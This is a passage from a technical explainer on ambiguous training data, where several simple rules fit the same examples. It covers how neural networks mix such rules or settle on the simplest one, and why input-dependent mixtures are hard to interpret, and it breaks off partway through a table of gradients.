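# Ambiguous training data and uninterpretable mixtures of simple rules

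## How one training set can support several different rules

A training set is ambiguous when two or more qualitatively different rules label every example in it correctly. Each rule may be simple enough for a person to state and apply. But a learning program receives only the examples, and the function it learns may match one of the rules or blend them in a way nobody would have written down. This matters for interpretability research, the effort to make models understandable to people, because it suggests that a model can be hard to understand even when its task is easy.

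### Classifiers, loss and generalization

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a patient's record, and returns a label. Binary classification, the simplest case, has two labels, 0 and 1. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, use a standard set-up in which the classifier outputs a probability *p* that the label is 1, and rounding *p* gives the predicted label. The training set is a list of inputs with their correct labels. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make a loss small, the loss being a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. Theirs is the cross-entropy, which is the average over the training set of

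$$-t\log p-(1-t)\log(1-p),$$

where *t* is the correct label. An example with label 1 adds almost nothing to the loss when *p* is near 1 and a great deal when *p* is near 0.

Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model with 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 80 percent. Developers want a model to generalize, which means labeling inputs correctly when they played no part in training. They usually estimate how well it generalizes by testing it on a random share of the data that they set aside. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out that this test guarantees only average performance on further data from the same source.

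Interpretability has no agreed measure. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) observe that every classifier has some implicit decision rule, however opaque, and they call a model interpretable if it explains its predictions in a form that people can understand. The word "rule" alone means something narrower, a simple function from inputs to labels that a person can state and apply.

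### Three rules for two quadrants

Ross's 2018 master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives about the smallest possible example. The inputs are points in a plane with coordinates *x* and *y*. Both coordinates are positive for every point in class 1 and negative for every point in class 0. A vertical boundary, a horizontal boundary, and a diagonal one (the rule "*x* + *y* is positive") each separate the classes perfectly.

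| Quadrant | Training data | "*x* is positive" | "*y* is positive" | "*x* + *y* is positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | class 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower left | class 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper left | none | 0 | 1 | 1 if *y* is larger in size than *x*, otherwise 0 |
| Lower right | none | 1 | 0 | 1 if *x* is larger in size than *y*, otherwise 0 |

The upper-right and lower-left quadrants are the agreement region, where all three rules give the same label. The two empty quadrants are the disagreement region, where at least two rules differ. At the point (−3, 5) the three rules give 0, 1 and 1; at (−5, 3) they give 0, 1 and 0. Over a square centred on the origin, the first two rules differ on half the area, and the diagonal rule differs from each of them on a quarter.

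Neither the loss nor a random test set helps to choose between the three rules. If each rule is turned into a probability that rises from 0 to 1 across its boundary, making the rise steeper brings the cross-entropy towards zero for all three. A random test set comes from the same two quadrants as the training data, so each rule scores 100 percent on it too, and a million more points from those quadrants would not separate the rules. But a single point at (−3, 5) with the label 0 would rule out both "*y* is positive" and "*x* + *y* is positive".

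More than these three rules fit the training data. Any sum of *x* and *y* with positive weights fits, as do "*x* or *y* is positive", "*x* and *y* are both positive", and any curved boundary that stays within the empty quadrants. Many of these rules combine the first two, and "*x* + *y* is positive" is the simplest of them.

Ross opens the thesis with an example from a 2012 textbook by David Barber. A father stands with his son on a motorway bridge and calls out whenever a sports car passes below. After ten minutes, the boy thinks he understands. When an old red Volkswagen Beetle passes, he shouts that it is a sports car, because all sports cars are red. The sports cars his father had pointed out were presumably all red, so "it is a sports car" and "it is red" fitted the lesson equally well, and the Beetle was the boy's first car from the disagreement region. Ross's point is that people usually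 add explanations when they teach each other, whereas a machine-learning system typically gets only questions and answers.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Gaps like the two empty quadrants often come from the way people collect data. A clinic that enrols only clearly healthy and gravely ill people will have few records in which one symptom suggests illness and another suggests health. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, list selection bias as one of the usual reasons that training data differ from the data a model is later used on. They also drew several two-dimensional datasets with gaps and observed that two classifiers can agree completely on the training points but disagree completely in the gaps.

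Some features go together outside the dataset too. Boats tend to appear against blue water, the example in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), so the rules "there is a boat" and "the background is blue" would sort many collections of photographs the same way. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) cites an association between freight cars and graffiti in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such pairings are seldom perfect. If the training set contains enough boats on grey water or freight cars without graffiti, the intended rule fits visibly better than its rival. Ambiguity in real data is therefore usually a matter of degree, and the exact ties in the quadrant example are an idealization.

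In a small sample, several rules can fit equally well by chance. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) notes that a feature can be independent of the label in the population and still match it in a particular sample. A feature that amounts to a coin toss matches ten labels in a row with probability 1/1,024, so among 5,000 such features about five will fit ten examples perfectly. With twenty examples, the expected number drops to about 0.005. Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), pairs of models trained on labels alone made identical test predictions more often as the training set grew. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer, uses training sets of 100 to 8,000 examples, with 300 random draws at each size, and assumes that the smaller sets represent a less settled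 problem. That assumption holds only for ties produced by chance. If every photograph of a boat also shows blue water, adding more such photographs won't help a model tell the two apart.

The last source is redundancy, which can be harmless. A newsgroup post about Christianity contains many words that reveal its topic, and a classifier could rely on any of several selections of them. Ross and colleagues saw signs of this in 2017 when they trained a series of networks to tell such posts from posts about atheism, penalizing each network for relying on the words that had mattered most to earlier ones. The important words changed from one network to the next, while accuracy on the training posts mostly stayed high. Accuracy on the test posts was unstable, though, so the substitute words were not always as good. When two clues are equally reliable, the choice between them matters only for inputs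 in which one is missing or misleading.

### What an ambiguous dataset is not

Label noise, where some labels are wrong, is a different defect from ambiguity. The quadrant data contain no wrong labels, and a wrong label in the upper-right quadrant would count against all three rules equally. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* makes the same distinction. Its misleading cues are features of the input, and none of its reported synthetic datasets has deliberately corrupted labels.

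A training set can be ambiguous even if the people who labelled it agreed. The rules that fit it agree on every training example and conflict only on other inputs. By contrast, *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression* (2025) describes a search for rules that conflict on the training examples themselves, and suggests that one possible cause is that several people labelled the data with opposite understandings of the same term.

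A third use of the word concerns single inputs. In *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026), an applicant named Mike is an ambiguous case because five of ten equally good models accept him and five reject him. Points in the disagreement region may be ambiguous in this sense, but they don't have to be. Ten networks that had all learned the same diagonal would agree about (−3, 5), even though the dataset would be just as ambiguous.

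Having several explanations of one fixed model is also different from having several rules that fit the training data. In 2017, Ross and colleagues made a dataset by attaching measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours, so that either part could predict the label. Their network averaged 92 percent accuracy on test data and 81 percent once they removed the four flower measurements, so it depended on them. One explanation method, the input gradient (the rate at which the output changes as each input feature changes), revealed this dependence. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, picked out a single tumour feature instead. Both methods were describing the same function, and one described it better. An ambiguous dataset allows training to produce different functions, and even a perfect explanation method would show only which one it had produced.

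Ambiguity is hardest to distinguish from a conflict between the training data and the model's purpose. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The doctors may have known things that the picture does not show. If so, the marks carry extra information, and the most accurate predictor on that data has to use them. The rule the clinic wants then scores worse in training, so the data does not support both rules equally. Similarly, a well-known pneumonia model associated asthma with a lower risk of death, which was a real pattern because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Ross tells this story alongside the one about the sports cars, but D'Amour and colleagues class it as a structural conflict. They seem right to do so, because further records from the same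 hospitals would have confirmed the dangerous rule.

### The claim in three steps

The argument that ambiguous data produce models that are hard to understand has three parts:

1. Several simple rules fit the training data.
2. A flexible learner, meaning a model and training method able to represent many functions, returns a combination of those rules.
3. The combination is harder for people to understand than any one of the rules.

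Ross and colleagues asserted in 2017 that real datasets with many features are "often full of ambiguities". A year later, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez made the full argument, warning that when several distinct models are accurate on such data, "standard techniques will likely recover a complex model that combines them". They supported this with experiments in which neural networks, logistic regression and decision trees all learned mixtures from data built so that several known functions agree. They offered much less support for the claim that combinations are harder to understand, writing that "one can certainly argue" it and leaving studies with human users to future work.

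Outside constructed examples, the evidence that one training set can support several rules comes largely from D'Amour and colleagues. They trained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets a network's starting point. Accuracy on ordinary test data held steady, but performance on inputs designed to probe particular behaviours varied from one trained model to the next. They call such a training procedure underspecified, and relate their work to research on Rashomon sets, the collections of all models that perform about equally well on a problem. This is strong evidence that the data and training procedure together often don't determine how a model will behave. It is weaker evidence that *simple* rules are among the candidates, since two models can behave differently without either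 matching a rule a person could state.

Each step can fail while the others hold. The first fails when the training set contains enough examples on which the rules disagree. The second failed in an experiment from the 2017 paper. Ross and colleagues made five-by-five-pixel images in which either of two rules separated the classes perfectly: the four corner pixels had the same colour, or the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. A network that could have used both rules learned the corner rule every time they restarted the training. Hybrids of the two rules appeared only when the researchers penalized reliance on the corners. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes a related theoretical result in which a misleading feature competes with the intended one and eventually suppresses it.

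The second step does hold on the quadrant data. The network in Ross's thesis, trained from different random starts, tended to learn a diagonal boundary that depended on both coordinates. But the third step is doubtful in this case, because the combination "*x* + *y* is positive" fits on one line and takes one addition to check. A mixture would have to be much more complicated than that to be called uninterpretable.

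## When neural network training combines rules and when it settles on one

Theory predicts the diagonal boundary that Ross's network learned on the quadrant data, at least for a simpler model called a linear classifier. This model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and predicts class 1 if the score is positive. Gradient descent, the basic training method, changes the weights in steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Many sets of weights can separate the two classes in such data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the proportions between the weights approach those of the classifier with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point.

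Training favors a large margin even though the loss has no margin term. Once the model classifies every example correctly, larger weights always lower the cross-entropy a little further, so the weights grow without limit. As they grow, each example's share of the gradient shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary. The nearest examples soon account for almost all of the gradient, and further training mostly moves the boundary away from them.

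### The pull towards a combination

Take the smallest version of the quadrant data, with one training point at (1, 1) in class 1 and one at (−1, −1) in class 0. A classifier with positive weights *a* on *x* and *b* on *y* has its boundary at a distance of

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

from both points. The rules "*x* is positive" and "*y* is positive" each set one of the weights to zero, and each has a margin of 1. Equal weights give √2, about 1.41, and no other choice does better. Using both coordinates puts more distance between the classes. With *K* coordinates that all equal 1 in one class and −1 in the other, equal weights give a margin of √*K*.

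Even a classifier that starts with a single rule drifts towards the mixture. The two coordinates are equal at both training points, so every step adds the same amount to both weights. With a step size of 1 and the loss summed over the two points, weights that start at (1, 0) reach about (2, 1) after four steps. The difference between the weights stays at 1 but becomes smaller relative to them as they grow. Progress then becomes extremely slow. Reaching (10, 9) takes about 45 million steps, by which point the loss on each point is around six billionths. Soudry and colleagues proved that this slowness is general, because the distance to the maximum-margin solution shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A classifier that starts with a large weight on one rule can therefore stay near that rule for a long time. From (10, 0), it takes about 35,000 steps to reach (11, 1).

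The theorem covers only linear classifiers and one restricted kind of deep network, and the preference it describes is specific to gradient descent. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximizes a margin measured differently, and by that measure "*x* is positive", "*y* is positive" and the diagonal have equal margins on these two points. Soudry and colleagues also note that Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, favors different solutions. Ross trained his networks with Adam, so the theorem doesn't strictly explain their diagonal boundaries.

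Still, nonlinear models also tend to combine rules. In 2018, Ross and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on three two-dimensional datasets, each containing only points where a chosen pair of rules agree. The first pair was "*x* is positive" and "*y* is positive", and the second was the same pair rotated by 60 degrees. The third was "*xy* is positive" and "*x*² − *y*² is positive", neither of which a straight boundary can express. The networks learned a dense combination of the two rules every time. In each pair, one rule is a rotated copy of the other, so neither is harder to learn. The experiments are therefore clear evidence that networks mix evenly matched rules, but they don't show what happens when one rule is harder to learn than the other.

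### What a combination costs away from the training data

The diagonal is a fixed-weight mixture, meaning that each rule has the same weight on every input. Its cost is easy to calculate if later inputs fall evenly in all directions around the origin. Two straight boundaries that cross there at an angle θ then give different labels to a share θ/π of the inputs. Suppose that *K* linear rules have weight vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another. Their sum makes the same angle with each of them, and the cosine of that angle is 1/√*K*. The mixture therefore agrees with each rule on a share of inputs equal to

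$$1-\frac{\arccos\left(1/\sqrt{K}\right)}{\pi}.$$

The table compares this with choosing one of the *K* rules at random. The chosen rule is the right one with probability 1/*K* and otherwise agrees with the right rule half the time.

| Number of rules, *K* | Equal mixture: agreement with each rule | One rule chosen at random: average agreement with the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
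| 3 | 69.6% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 60.2% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 53.2% | 50.5% |

On average, mixing two rules is as accurate as choosing one blindly, and mixing more than two is slightly more accurate. But the mixture is never entirely right, whichever rule is intended, whereas a classifier that uses only one rule sometimes is. As *K* grows, accuracy on the training data stays at 100 percent and the margin goes up with √*K*, while the agreement goes down.

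A small image experiment in Ross's thesis gives a similar figure. Each image shows a white square on a plain background, and the images vary in the square's size, its position and the brightness of the background. In the training images, small squares always have dark backgrounds and large squares light ones, so either clue predicts the label. Ross then made two test sets in which size and brightness vary separately. Only size predicts the label in one, and only brightness does in the other. A normally trained network with one hidden layer scored about 75 percent on each.

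That matches the formula for two rules, but a different rule could produce the same scores. Suppose size and brightness agree on half of the test images and the network labels all of those correctly. If it follows size on a share *q* of the other half, it scores (1 + *q*)/2 on the size test and (2 − *q*)/2 on the brightness test. The two scores always add up to 150 percent, and both are 75 percent whenever the network follows each clue equally often when they conflict. The rule "the square is large and the background is light" would do that too. The result does rule out a network that had settled on one clue, which would have scored 100 percent on one test and 50 percent on the other. Ross called the experiment a preliminary proof of concept.

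Ross and colleagues saw the same pattern with three clues. They used dSprites, a collection of small drawings of simple shapes, and kept only those whose scale, horizontal position and vertical position were all above or all below their medians. Their classifier used a compressed representation that another network had learned from the whole collection. On test sets where only one of the three clues determined the label, the classifier did better than guessing but worse than it could have done by using that clue alone.

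### The pull towards the simplest rule

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found almost the opposite when they made some rules simpler than others. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. In one of their synthetic datasets, each input has 50 coordinates, any one of which predicts the label perfectly. On the simple coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separates them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. They then rotated the data at random, so no single input to the network corresponded to one of these coordinates.

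To find out what a trained network relied on, the researchers scrambled some of the coordinates, replacing their values with values from other examples, which broke their connection with the label. They then measured AUC, which is how well the network's scores separate the two classes, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the simple coordinate, but it stayed at 1.0 and the scores barely changed when they scrambled all the complex coordinates together. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, as did a network with 2,000 hidden units when the dataset had 249 complex coordinates and one simple one.

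The networks could learn the complex coordinates. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple one, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 percent accuracy with the rest. A test on images gave a similar result. The researchers stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST with a photograph from CIFAR-10, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when given only the photographs.

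Networks still favored the simple coordinate when this lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, that coordinate could predict only 95 percent of the labels, while each of the other coordinates, with seven bands, could predict all of them. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored 94 to 95 percent on test data and dropped to chance when the researchers scrambled the simple coordinate. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this result.

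These networks would be confidently wrong on inputs where the rules disagree. Shah and colleagues point out that a network ignoring the complex features has high confidence even when several of them contradict the simple one. A user who saw only the network's output probability could not tell that the rules disagreed.

This seems to contradict training's tendency to find a large margin. Shah and colleagues observe that the boundary with the largest margin would also use the complex features, and they prove that a network with one hidden layer can fail to find it. Their proof uses data with *d* coordinates, of which one is simple, one has three bands, and the rest are noise. The weights on the banded coordinate hardly change from their starting values, while those on the simple coordinate grow to be roughly √*d* times as large, even when the banded coordinate separates the classes by a much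 wider gap.

The two results are compatible if we account for the shape of the boundary. Soudry's theorem compares straight boundaries, which gain little from a feature whose classes alternate in bands. On the quadrant data, "*x* is positive", "*y* is positive" and "*x* + *y* is positive" each need one straight piece, so a preference for few pieces doesn't separate them, and training settles on the diagonal because it has the largest margin. If one rule needs one piece and the other needs four, a boundary that uses both is more complicated than the simple rule, so the preference for few pieces works against mixing.

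A more general definition of simplicity leads to the same conclusion. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) sought to define the bias rigorously, without relying on hand-built features. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), they found that these networks tend to depend on only a low-dimensional projection of the input, meaning a few weighted sums of the features. A network that uses only *x* + *y* depends on one such sum, just like a network that uses only *x*. So under this definition, simplicity bias doesn't imply that a network will pick a single human-readable rule.

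### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a mechanism that could produce simplicity bias in what networks learn. In two-class classification with cross-entropy loss, the training signal from an example is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. At the start of training, *p* is about 0.5, so 1 − *p* is also about 0.5. Once a quickly learned feature has raised *p* to 0.99, 1 − *p* is 0.01 and the signal is about fifty times weaker. The network has to learn slower features in the same example from this weaker signal.

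The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea to features of different strength. Its main theorem covers two features whose learning is coupled in a linearized network, an approximation that suits very wide networks. Making the stronger feature even stronger causes the trained network to respond less to the weaker one.

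The features in this theorem are the principal directions of the data inside the network, which need not match the rules a person would name. For a linear classifier on the quadrant data, with both coordinates varying equally, the strongest direction is *x* + *y* and the weaker one is *x* − *y*. Starvation then suppresses the difference between the coordinates but does not push the network to drop either one. So starvation, the usual explanation for why networks settle on one rule, supports the mixture in this case.

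In an experiment in *Gradient Starvation*, a small change in the data determined whether a network used both input coordinates or only one. The training points formed two interlocking crescents in a plane, and the network had 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them with a margin of 0.1, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Its boundary ran very close to the training points, although a curved one could have stayed farther away. The simple rule had to fit the training data perfectly to prevent the network from learning the other rule. If it had left some examples wrong or barely right, some of the training signal would have remained for learning the other rule.

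### Ease of learning against reliability

Real rules usually differ in both ease and reliability, and Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, varied the two separately. Their inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contained a hard one based on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two digits is 1. The hard feature matched the label in 90 percent of cases, while they varied the easy feature's match rate from 50 percent (chance) to 100 percent. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and measured its reliance on each feature with test data in which the other was uninformative.

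When the easy feature was close to useless, the network relied on the hard one. It shifted gradually toward the easy feature as that feature became more reliable, and already preferred it when it was right 80 percent of the time, although the hard feature was still right more often. Because the shift was gradual, the network may have combined the two features at settings in between. However, there were only five training runs at each setting, and the two features were equally reliable only where both were right 90 percent of the time.

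Hermann and Lampinen also tested exact ties, using pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on tasks where either of two features predicted the label perfectly. They then fitted linear decoders to the networks' internal activations to measure how easily each feature could be decoded. Colour was always much easier to decode than shape, and shape was always much easier than texture. They found the same order in the untrained networks, so they suggest inspecting an untrained network to predict, with little computation, which features it will use after training. However, a decoder measures what a network represents, and the network's predictions may not depend on all of it.

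Difficulty may also explain why Ross's network always learned the corner rule on the five-by-five-pixel images, since there are only four ways for the four corners to match but 24 ways for the three top pixels to all differ.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2023) calls the two quantities predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how well a feature predicts the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract and use it. The paper's theory implies that a bias towards available features is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), but not in a linear network.

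A linear classifier can depend mostly on one feature even when two features fit the training data equally well. If the *x* axis of the two-point example is stretched by a factor of three, the points lie at (3, 1) and (−3, −1). The maximum-margin weights become (3, 1), with a margin of about 3.16, compared with 3 for *x* alone. Since *x* is also three times as large as *y*, it contributes nine times as much to the score. On inputs spread evenly in all directions and then stretched in the same way, the classifier agrees with "*x* is positive" 96 percent of the time and with "*y* is positive" only 54 percent. The training method still combines the rules, but anyone testing the classifier would conclude that it had chosen one. Rescaling the features to a common range, a routine step in data preparation, would restore the even mixture.

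Availability is harder to define for rules like "there is a boat" and "the background is blue". *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing measures of feature simplicity: few linear pieces, low frequency, easy decoding before training, or dependence on a low-dimensional projection. These measures may rank two rules differently. Choosing a measure after seeing which rule the network follows explains very little, so a fair test of simplicity bias requires choosing the measure in advance.

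### Regularization, architecture and the amount of data

Regularization changes training to discourage certain solutions, but the usual kinds don't seem to make a network use a rule it would otherwise ignore. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not change Shah and colleagues' results or produce a curved boundary in the crescent experiment.

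*Gradient Starvation* proposes replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's scores, a method called spectral decoupling. In the linearized theory, this removes the coupling that lets a strong feature hold back the learning of a weak one. The paper tested the method on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green digits that the network must sort into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90 percent of the training images but in only 10 percent of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75 percent of them.

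Ordinary training gave 23.7 percent accuracy on the test images, and the penalty raised it to 68.4 percent. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0 percent. The penalized network had still learned to use colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, it scored 9.4 percent, the same as the ordinary network. But it had also learned to use shape, and it relied more on shape when both clues were present. The researchers had access to the test data when they chose the penalty's strength, so the figures show what the penalty can achieve rather than what a developer should expect from it.

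This remedy is awkward for interpretability because it makes the network more robust by having it combine two rules instead of relying on one. Someone who wanted a model that follows a single readable rule would be worse off, unless the network had been relying on the wrong rule.

Architecture has mattered less than one might expect, at least when the rules differ in difficulty. The preference for the simplest rule appeared in every type of network that Shah and colleagues tried. A larger network can represent more complicated mixtures but won't necessarily learn them. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* argues from other people's recent results that larger networks often have an additional bias towards simple solutions, but it doesn't test this on data with tied rules.

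The same 2025 paper cites findings that transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn simple interactions between inputs before complex ones. Stopping training early should therefore favour the simpler rule. Longer training helps the network learn a harder rule only if the simpler one still makes errors. In the crescent experiment, the simple rule made no errors, and longer training did not lead the network to use the second coordinate. With two equally easy linear rules, however, longer training slowly evens out the mixture.

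Recent theory adds the size of the training set to these conditions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where a good rule keeps the combined length of two descriptions short, one of the rule and one of the labels given the rule. Suppose a simple rule takes 20 bits to describe and is wrong on 10 percent of examples, while a complex rule takes 500 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the simple rule's mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the complex rule gives a shorter total description after roughly 1,000 examples. Marty and colleagues report that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

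This revises the 2020 account, in which the preference for simple features looked nearly absolute. Under the newer account, a network should give up a simple but unreliable feature once it has enough data. The two accounts still conflict somewhat. Shah and colleagues had enough examples for their networks to learn the seven-band coordinates perfectly when those were the only ones available, yet the networks stayed with the 95 percent coordinate when they had it. Evidently, a network can need more data to learn a rule when an easier one is also available.

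If two rules both fit the training data perfectly, neither needs corrections, so the compression account predicts that training will favor the shorter one however many examples are added. It will favor a mixture only if the mixture is also short to describe, as "*x* + *y* is positive" is. The account also suggests why a few counterexamples may not be enough, because listing rare exceptions adds little to the length of a description. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 1,387 of about 162,000 training images show blond men. *Gradient Starvation* reports on a network that told blond from dark hair with 94.6 percent accuracy overall, but only 40.4 percent on its worst group, the blond men. A version of the penalty on scores raised the worst-group accuracy to 83.2 percent.

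A second revision is that a network whose predictions follow one rule can still carry information about another. In the earlier tests on stacked digits and photographs, replacing the photograph made no difference to the networks' predictions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to these images with a spectral analysis that treats the top-ranked components as the most important features, and finds that networks do generally encode information about the photographs. The older tests measured the effect on the output, so they would miss information that didn't change the predictions.

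## Why a mixture is hard to read when its weights change with the input

The combination "*x* + *y* is positive" is readable because both coordinates count equally at every point. A flexible network can also learn combinations whose balance shifts, so that it follows "*x* is positive" on some inputs and "*y* is positive" on others. One formula covers both cases:

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(\mathbf{x})\,f_k(\mathbf{x}),\qquad w_k(\mathbf{x})\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(\mathbf{x})=1.$$

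The bold **x** is the whole input, not one coordinate. Each *f*ₖ is the output of one rule, which can be a probability or exactly 0 or 1, and *w*ₖ is the weight on that rule. Rounding *f* gives the predicted label. The gate is the function that sets the weights. In an input-dependent mixture, the weights change with the input.

Some models have this form by design. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) traces it to the 1991 "mixture of experts", in which the rules are called experts and the gate is often called a router. An ordinary neural network has no separate gate, but the formula can still describe its predictions as long as each predicted label matches the label from at least one rule.

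### What the training data leave undecided

Suppose every rule labels every training example correctly. For an example with label *t*, every *f*ₖ equals *t*, and since the weights sum to 1, the mixture's output is also *t*. Any gate therefore labels the training data perfectly, even one that picks a rule at random for each input.

Little changes if the rules output probabilities. When every rule gives the correct label a probability above one half, so does any weighted average of them. Cross-entropy loss is also convex in the probability, so the mixture's loss on an example can't exceed the highest loss among the rules. If each rule's loss is below 0.001, so is the loss of every mixture. Training can still lower the loss slightly by moving weight to the rule that is most confident about a given example. But a rule's confidence depends on how steeply its probability rises across its boundary,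 which doesn't indicate whether it is the intended rule.

The same argument fixes the label of a new input only when all the rules agree on it. Where two rules disagree, putting all the weight on one gives the label 0 and putting it all on the other gives 1, so a free gate can produce any pattern of labels there. In the upper-left quadrant of the earlier example, "*y* is positive" gives 1 everywhere and "*x* is positive" gives 0. A gate that follows the *y* rule inside the outline of a cat and the *x* rule outside it would produce a cat-shaped region of 1s in that quadrant. Although the classifier would be a mixture of two one-line rules, describing it would require describing the cat's outline.

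A reader told that a classifier combines these two rules can therefore predict its output only in the two quadrants that contain training data. *Diverse Rule Sets* (Zhang, 2020) raises a similar problem with collections of if-then rules, arguing that overlapping rules create ambiguity and hinder interpretation. When two rules apply to the same input, the reader also has to know which one prevails. The paper proposes learning rules that overlap as little as possible.

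A trained network is unlikely to draw a boundary shaped like a cat, because training favors large margins or simple boundaries. But we know this from the training method and couldn't learn it from a list of the rules.

### Counting the possible mixtures

Three yes-or-no rules can respond to an input in eight ways, from 000 (all no) to 111 (all yes). If the training data contain only 000 and 111, a classifier that depends only on the three answers can label the six unseen patterns in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Every unseen pattern contains at least one no and at least one yes, so a gate can produce either label by choosing which rule to follow. All 64 labelings are therefore mixtures of the three rules, but only three of them follow a single rule throughout.

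Apart from exact ties, a fixed-weight mixture of three firm rules can only match one of the rules or a majority vote. If one rule has more than half the weight, it decides every case. If every rule has less than half, any two that agree outvote the third. The other 60 completions need weights that change with the pattern.

Now suppose the gate can also distinguish four contexts, such as four hospitals. There are then 24 unseen cases and 2²⁴ completions, about 16.8 million.

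| Kind of completion | One context | Four contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 64 | 16,777,216 |
| Changing a rule's answer from no to yes never changes the label from yes to no | 18 | 104,976 |
| One rule alone in each context | 3 | 81 |
| The same fixed weights everywhere | 4 | 4 |
| The same rule alone everywhere | 3 | 3 |

The second row excludes completions in which extra support for "yes" can produce a "no", but more than 100,000 possibilities remain.

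These counts measure how much a list of the rules leaves out, not how hard a particular classifier is to read. The 16.8 million completions include the three pure rules, but most of the others have no short description. There are fewer than 2¹⁴ binary strings shorter than 14 digits, so in any coding system chosen beforehand, fewer than one completion in a thousand has a description that short. A completion picked at random would nearly always take close to the full table to describe. Training doesn't pick at random, though, and simplicity bias favors the completions that have short descriptions.

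A patient reader could get through a table of 24 entries in a few minutes, but the task gets harder with more rules. Ten rules have 1,022 unseen patterns in each context, or 4,088 in four contexts. A network can also respond to features that none of the rules use, so its contexts needn't be few or even distinct.

### What an input gradient misses

One way to investigate a gate is to examine the classifier's input gradient, written ∇*f*. For a mixture, the product rule of calculus gives

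$$\nabla f=\sum_k w_k\,\nabla f_k+\sum_k f_k\,\nabla w_k.$$

The terms with ∇*f*ₖ show how the rules respond to the input, and those with ∇*w*ₖ show how the balance between the rules shifts. Suppose that all the rules output the same value, *c*, at some input. The gate's contribution is then

$$\sum_k c\,\nabla w_k=c\,\nabla\sum_k w_k=c\,\nabla 1=0.$$

At such an input, the gradient contains no trace of the features that control the gate.

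For example, suppose the quadrant data has a third feature, *z*. One rule outputs σ(*x*) and the other σ(*y*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The *x* rule has weight *w* = σ(*z*), and the *y* rule has weight 1 − *w*. The gate then contributes (σ(*x*) − σ(*y*))∇*w* to the gradient. The table gives the gradient at three points where *z* = 0.

| (*x*, *y*) | Output of *x* rule | Output of *y* rule | Change with *x* | Change with *y* | Change with *z* |
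|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0 |
| (2, 5) | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.052 | 0.003 | −0.028 |
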